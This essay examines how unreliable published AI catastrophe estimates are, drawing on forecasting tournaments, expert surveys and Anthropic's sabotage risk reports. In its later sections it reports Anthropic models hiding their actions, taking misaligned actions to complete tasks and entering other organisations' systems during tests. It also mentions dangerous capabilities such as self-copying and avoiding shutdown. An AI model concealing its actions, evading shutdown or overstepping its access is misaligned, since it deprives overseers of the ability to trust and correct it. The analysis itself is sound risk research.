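# Telling the public how unreliable AI risk estimates are

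## What an AI risk estimate is and what it means for one to be unreliable

An AI risk estimate is a stated judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm. It can be a number, a range or a word such as "low". AI companies publish such estimates about their own models, researchers give them in interviews and on social media, and governments consult them when deciding what to prepare for. The estimates that attract the most attention concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, so there is little to check these estimates against, and some of the people who make them admit this. The question is whether they have a professional duty to tell the public how unreliable their estimates are.

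An estimate's unreliability matters most to people who must act on the estimate and cannot redo it. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point in AI. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The same day, the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

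Burnham, members of parliament and voters cannot rerun the Institute's analysis. Some listeners could take "highly uncertain" as a reason to discount the warning, while others could become more alarmed because the danger might be greater than the Institute thinks.

### Four kinds of estimate

AI companies mostly express their risk estimates in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose a stated level of catastrophic risk. An early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered the risk that a model might act on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,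 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Individual experts tend to give their risk estimates as numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treats that post as the moment when such figures became mainstream.

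A panel's forecast pools many people's estimates. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a specialist in forecasting rather than in AI, put it at 0.38%.

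Governments keep risk registers, which sort dangers by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and places a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in the 5–25% band. It does not assign AI to a band, because the government treats AI as a slow-moving "chronic" risk and assesses it by a separate method.

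These forms differ in how far the speaker can be held to account. Harford recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert predictions were too vague to test, and decided to tie forecasts to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A rating of "low" can't be tested this way because it gives no number to compare with events. Figures for "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, often can't be either. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people who quote one mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure has a clear event and deadline, but, as Harford remarks, waiting is not a satisfactory test when the event is everyone's death.

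Gold (2026), an engineer writing on a personal blog, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that a "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title is an expert estimate. The speaker may have meant something looser. As Harford points out, people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as to guide decisions, and a bare percentage doesn't show which purpose the speaker had.

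### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability expresses how likely something is, from 0% to 100%. For a die, it matches a long-run frequency, because over many throws a six comes up about one time in six. Extinction can happen only once, so a probability of extinction expresses the speaker's degree of confidence that it will happen. Such an estimate, taken alone, is almost impossible to prove wrong, because an estimate of 10% is compatible with the event either happening or not happening.

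A set of estimates can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 100 events. If 10 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 30 happen, the forecaster's estimate was a third of the actual rate.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a record like this into one figure. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all N forecasts:

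Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. When 10 of the 100 events happen, each of those 10 adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total and each of the other 90 adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so the score is (8.1 + 0.9)/100 = 0.09. When 30 happen, the score is (24.3 + 0.7)/100 = 0.25, which is what anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. If the forecaster had said 30% each time, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 comes from bad calibration. The other 0.21 would remain even with good calibration, because the forecaster could not tell which 30 events would happen.

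Bad luck does not explain the second record. If each event really had an independent 10% chance, the number that happened would usually be within about three of 10, and 30 would be almost impossible. Luck is much harder to rule out for rarer events. When a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 events, the chance that none of them happens is about 37% if 1% is right and about 90% if the true figure is 0.1%. Seeing none happen therefore does little to distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too high.

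*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* extends this point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every risk smaller than that, some of them enormously. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take on the order of a trillion graded forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

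Most of that huge number comes from grading the two forecasters on different questions. If both answered the same ones, the same arithmetic gives roughly 80,000, and using only events with a probability below 1% would bring it down to under a thousand. So people can in principle test forecasts of rare events, if the events are small enough to recur and somebody counts them. Such a test cannot show whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction. The essay gives the example of a forecaster whose good record on elections would be no reason to believe their prediction that aliens will land within a year.

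An estimate is unreliable when its basis is weak, either because similar past judgements have been inaccurate or because nobody can check them.

### Three things that "uncertain" can mean

The Institute's phrase "highly uncertain" does not by itself separate three quite different situations.

The event may be a matter of chance. Someone who has inspected a fair die does not know which face will come up next, but their estimate of one in six for each face is correct, and further study would not improve it.

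An estimate may also be unreliable because the evidence behind it is thin. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face is known to have a star, so the evidence firmly supports a chance of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Since only two faces are known to be blank, the chance could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to ignorance, and seeing the other three faces would close it.

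An estimate may also be unreliable because its method has a poor record, however much evidence goes into it. The forecaster whose 10% events happened 30 times in 100 might have used extensive evidence and sophisticated models. We can discover this problem by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

The last two are uncertainty about the estimate, as distinct from the chance it describes, and a single percentage doesn't show them. In an example from Lohn, two experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25. One assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and nothing to "don't know". The other has almost no evidence either way, and assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to "don't know". Both say 25% because a quarter of the evidence each has points to catastrophe.

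Lohn argues that ignorance is the dominant form of uncertainty about AI and will remain so for some time. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, agrees. He recently gave a figure of 10–20%, but Scribner quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

### Why "1%, and we are guessing" is a different message

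Decision-makers usually need to know how reliable an AI risk estimate is, because most decisions about AI can be revisited or leave time to learn more. A Bayesian could object that a probability is a degree of belief that already takes the speaker's ignorance into account, so a decision-maker needs only the number. That is right for a single bet with no chance to learn more.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a model. Release would bring 2 units of benefit, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm (both figures are invented), and the company estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1%. If the regulator trusts the method behind that estimate, the expected harm is 1 unit, release has a net expected benefit of 1 unit, and there is nothing to gain from six more months of study.

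Now suppose the 1% is a guess, with a nine-in-ten chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but a test that could tell the two cases apart would let the regulator approve the release in the safe case, for a net gain of 1.9, and refuse it in the dangerous one. The expected gain with the test is nine-tenths of 1.9, or 1.71, compared with 1 for releasing straight away, so the regulator should be willing to give up as much as 0.71 in money or delay to get the test done. If the company cannot say what its guess averages over, the regulator has reason to prefer precautions that do not depend on the number, such as releasing the model in stages.

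People also use these guesses in further calculations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group and a "skeptical" group gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 250, and it is hard to see how anyone would detect a change that small.

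### Disclosure, publication and bias

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on an estimate what its weaknesses are, in a form they can find and use. A company that puts a caveat on page 150 of a risk report has published it, but has not disclosed it to a minister who reads only the summary. A general disclaimer about uncertainty is not disclosure either, because it protects the speaker without helping the listener judge the estimate.

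On its own, "highly uncertain" is close to a disclaimer. The Institute did better elsewhere in the same letter. According to The Straits Times, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This traces the doubt to thin evidence on a specific question, so a minister can ask who is gathering more. The Prime Minister's Office wants countries to agree on guardrails, including that governments and the public hear about the risks, "with developers open about what they know". A developer could satisfy that wording without disclosing how reliable its knowledge is.

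Unreliability is also different from bias in a known direction. The owner of a clock that runs ten minutes fast can subtract ten minutes, but no subtraction will fix a clock that is wrong by an unknown amount. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that published figures run high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible if it then occurs, but hardly penalize overstatement, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the upper end of the range.

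These are good reasons to suspect that researchers' and forecasters' numbers are inflated. But they don't provide a correction factor, and according to the essay itself, nobody can measure how large the error is. They also have little bearing on company ratings, since a developer that wants to release a model has an obvious interest in a low rating. An estimate's weak basis is not evidence that the risk is either small or large.

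The basic argument for a duty to tell the public how unreliable AI risk estimates are is that people act on estimates they cannot check, while those who make them know, or could easily find out, that the basis is weak. On this view, people who aren't told about the weakness will trust an estimate too much, whether it is too high or too low, and the burden of telling them is small compared with what they could lose. Advisers in other fields have to say how far to trust advice given under these conditions, and people who estimate AI risk have no good reason to be exempt. Critics can contest every step. The estimates may be more reliable than they look, candor may reduce public trust that a government will need in an emergency, and a company that has admitted its doubts may later use the admission as an excuse.

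## How well calibrated judgements about AI risk have been

The closest we can get to testing catastrophe forecasts is to check how well the same people predict smaller events with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the 3% and 0.38% medians for extinction, made this possible. Between June and October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions had deadlines within three years, and others had deadlines as late as 2100.

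### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than they got. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
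| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to misjudge every result. If the results always occurred together, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasters may have made one big mistake rather than four, which would be weak evidence about their calibration.

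The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Adjusting every forecast towards faster change would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

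The forecasters had some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change does well on both, but it would fail to predict a catastrophe.

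Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, although the medians still did not beat the trend. A median helps when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel, but it can't remove an error they share. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection to pooled extinction forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. On AI progress, both of the tournament's groups did err in the same direction.

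The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run judgement to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero. A policymaker therefore can't use the results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Forecasting skill may still matter for judging extinction risk, because with only 38 questions a good score is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation.

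The underestimate of AI progress does not mean that the extinction forecasts were too low. A forecast of extinction combines several judgements: how soon very capable systems will arrive, whether they will have goals that endanger people, whether they could kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The resolved AI questions are mainly about the first. Someone who expected much slower progress than occurred could still have overestimated the danger.

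### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

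The two groups' medians started 250-fold apart, the gap that Lohn cites. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate may have caused little of even that small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

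The true risk is unknown, but if the evidence available in 2023 supported any single probability, at least one of the two groups' final medians was wrong by a factor of 13 or more. A figure of about 1.5% would be 13 times the skeptics' median and a thirteenth of the concerned group's, and any other figure would be further from one of them. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than usual, but estimates in the larger tournament also varied widely. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of AI experts' estimates there for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

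The institute also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities, which the tournament had measured, did not seem to be a strong crux. Both groups already thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

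The differences between the skeptics and the concerned group were harder to test. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

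One result does suggest that the numbers are not arbitrary. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the two groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore over timing and what counts as a catastrophe. A newspaper that reported only the 0.12% would give readers a poor idea of what the skeptics believed. Several skeptics thought the risk was already too high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

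### Catastrophe within five years

More recent surveys have asked about nearer deadlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from a list compiled at MIT, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by late 2030.

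The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. If they took cost-effective precautions, the panel's average would still be above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not the range in which the real risk probably lies. It would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that their panelists are risk specialists without a forecasting record, who may be more worried than other experts.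 Unfortunately, the statement about calibration is in a footnote, while the 10% figure is in the abstract.

These estimates can at least be checked against what happens. Expected numbers of events can be added up even when the events are connected, so with 18 risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, the expected number of categories reaching catastrophic harm by late 2030 is at least two out of 24. One attack could count in two categories, and people will argue about whether some of the non-financial thresholds, such as "global democratic collapse", have been met. But if no category has come close by then, that will be some evidence that the panel's figures were too high, provided nobody took the precautions in the meantime.

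The panel's numbers are compatible with the tournament's much lower ones because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Someone who saw 21.5% and 0.38% in two headlines couldn't tell that the figures were for different outcomes.

### Have the forecasts improved?

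Judgements about AI risk have been well calibrated on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop that year. The median prediction was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks (1.1 predicted, 1.13 achieved). It was too high on a software benchmark (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% predicted, 82% achieved).

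That is a much better result than the tournament's, but the two are hard to compare. The 2025 forecasters were looking one year ahead instead of about three. Most of them came from an AI newsletter's audience, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Those who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so short-run accuracy was again little help in choosing between long-run views.

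The forecasters did worse on the consequences of progress. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost double the $16 billion predicted. On one of the survey questions closest to catastrophic risk, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. Events with a 30% probability are common, so this proves little by itself. But Epoch AI notes that it fits an earlier study, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI models would help people with biological work.

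By 2026, forecasts of AI capabilities could look too low within weeks. In January a researcher who now works at METR published predictions for the year, and a month later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those on software engineering "already feel much too conservative". On 20 April the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey of LEAP, its standing panel of experts and superforecasters. It asked them to predict the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

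The panel's experts and superforecasters have been revising their forecasts and now disagree less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. This doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because in 2022 both groups agreed that AI would progress more slowly than it did.

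A question about mathematics shows how much a forecaster's record can depend on the exact terms of a question. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. Within a year of that survey, OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reports the checks on it.

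But LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. The answer for 2027 will be no, so Mayland's Brier score will be 0.02², or 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Somebody who gave 90% because they foresaw that AI would solve one of these problems in 2026 will score 0.81, which is terrible. Anyone who looks only at the scores will draw the wrong conclusion about who foresaw AI's progress.

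### Why a clean record says little about rare disasters

Instead of relying on forecasters, a developer might point out that it has released many models and none has caused a catastrophe. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a record shows. Suppose each release has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given value of p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n releases without a catastrophe, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the probability of one per release is below about 3/n.

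Bounding a risk at 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without the harm occurring. Bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million. A hypothetical developer with 60 harmless releases could rule out only risks above 5% per release, and few people would call 5% low. Bounding the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% takes about 300 years without one.

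Even those numbers favour the developer, because the rule assumes that all the trials are alike. AI companies release new models because they can do things that the old ones couldn't, so 300 harmless releases of weak models are little evidence that a strong one will be harmless. The risk of human extinction is also hard to judge from past survival, because anyone alive to check will find that extinction hasn't happened, however large the risk has been.

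Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the chance that an asteroid will end civilisation, even though none has, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. AI developers can count small failures too, but they have no comparable theory of how often a small failure would turn into a large one.

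### When the argument may be wrong

Without a usable record, a developer has to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, for example because tests show that a model lacks the abilities it would need. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), examined arguments of this sort, including physicists' case that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. A probability that comes out of an argument is only as good as the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", the probability of X is

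P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first term is what the developer has calculated, weighted by the chance that the calculation is right. The second is the risk that remains if it is wrong.

Suppose a company argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose too that, if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

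P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If more calculations lowered the company's own figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. The company would do better to have somebody look for a flaw in the argument.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which I made up for the example. At one in a hundred, the total would be about 100 in a million. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, and if the risk without the argument were below about one in 10,000, the possible flaw would no longer account for most of the total. The formula shows that a very small estimate needs a very reliable argument, but it doesn't supply a better estimate. An allowance of 1% for error is modest in a field as young as AI safety.

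Doubt about arguments also lowers high estimates, but by a much smaller proportion than it raises low ones. If somebody argues for a 90% chance of catastrophe, but the argument has a 30% chance of failing and the risk would be 1% if it failed, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 63%. Doubt reduces this estimate by about a third, whereas it multiplied the earlier low estimate by 11.

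### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued that the final probability in a risk assessment should include the chance that the assessment is wrong, and that this chance often dominates when the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this with approval and then use it to criticize the forecasters. They argue that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess that probability, which makes the result a guess too.

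Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic. One is to cite the frequency of similar events, but the events people have proposed, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to derive the probability from a theory, as with asteroid impacts. Researchers have tried to estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it is about what the brain uses, but the assumption is shaky and the estimate has no bearing on loss of control. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the tournament's participants gave, they found speculation that anyone could offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

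The evidence from the tournament and the adversarial collaboration mostly supports them. Forecasters who were more accurate in the short run didn't favour any particular view of the long run, and people whose estimates differed more than a hundredfold barely changed them after weeks of argument. So the premise that catastrophe estimates are weak holds, because nobody can check them and well-informed people disagree enormously. There is no record of past misses to show that these estimates are biased in one direction. Forecasts of AI progress do have such a record, and it is mixed.

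Narayanan and Kapoor go on to argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it should not, for instance, use these probabilities to justify limits on releasing AI models openly. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and think it may help companies with their own decisions.

Low estimates have no better basis than high ones. No reference class or theory supports 0.38%, or a company's rating of "low", any more than it supports 10%. A government that allows a release because the alarming forecasts are guesswork is still judging that the risk is tolerable, and that judgement is guesswork too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that freedom is the default, so the state has to justify restricting a release but not allowing it. That principle is reasonable when only the people taking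 a risk would suffer from it. But a catastrophe would also harm people who had no say in the release, and they could just as reasonably ask the company to justify exposing them to it. The probabilities can't settle who should have to prove their case. A company that publishes "low" in support of a release should give its readers the same warning about guesswork as a researcher who posts "10%".

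## What companies and governments now say about the weakness of their estimates

Anthropic publishes warnings about its own ratings, and some are blunter than the short ratings suggest. Between October 2025 and August 2026, it issued at least five documents rating the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. The first four put the risk at "very low", with small variations, and the fifth put it at "low".

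### From "very low" to "low"

The October 2025 pilot mainly covered Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think this was enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one at a time. They described the risk as "very low" but didn't judge whether that was low enough. They called the document a risk report because "safety case", the usual engineering term, might suggest that they had met a level of risk fixed in advance.

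Two reviews came out with the report, one by an internal team and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both teams accepted the rating but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers, and chose to publish with some disagreements unresolved. Anthropic also removed passages that might help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit. It showed the removed text to both teams and asked whether the cuts were appropriate, so METR, as an outside organisation, could check that nothing in that text undermined the rating.

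In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Company policy required a full argument of this kind only for models that had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) had decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote one anyway, explaining that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". This admission is useful because it identifies which judgement is weak and shows that it is getting harder to make. It appeared in the update log of the company's policy page, which few members of the public read. Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy to require regular reports on all its deployed models. The first was its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February.

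The next rating was for Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, put the risk at very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had hidden what they were doing. The company did not believe this made significantly harmful actions much more likely.

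Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the models it had on 15 July, changed the designation to "low". In a later document on another model, Anthropic attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that on 30 July the company had described three incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during tests. In the August report, Anthropic also said it thought that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

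In April the company judged that the risk had risen, but kept its two-word rating. In August it dropped one of the words, mostly because it trusted its own reasoning less, though it judged that its argument probably still supported both. A reader who sees only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the risk rose in August.

The Next Web goes too far in concluding that Anthropic changed the rating to reflect uncertainty, "not new evidence". The incidents gave Anthropic little evidence about whether its models would try to cause a catastrophe, but some about whether the company would notice dangerous behaviour, and the argument for a low rating depends heavily on noticing it.

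### How Anthropic argues for a rating

In the August report, risk means the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned models after safeguards have done their work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, explains how Anthropic breaks this down. It considers misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that only particular circumstances would trigger ("context-dependent"). For each kind it multiplies three quantities:

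Risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The company adds up the three results, then has to allow for misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose and for routes to catastrophe it hasn't thought of.

Anthropic supports the total with eight claims, nearly all of which have a word where the formula has a number:

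| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | "low" |
| 5. Safeguards mitigate harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
| 6. Safeguards mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
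| 7. The list of threats | "sufficient" |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "low" |

The company's policy page describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but they give likelihoods in words, which can't be multiplied. For unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader might understand "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated as 60%, which leaves a 5% × 40% = 2% chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards. Another might also use 60% but take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1%, which leaves 0.04%. Both are ordinary uses of English, yet the results differ by a factor of 50. Only the second result would fall in the lowest likelihood band of the UK's National Risk Register.

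The final "low" is even harder to translate into a percentage because it describes expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size. A 1% chance of one catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of another a hundred times worse have the same expected harm. Readers can't convert the word to a percentage unless the company also states how much harm it is counting.

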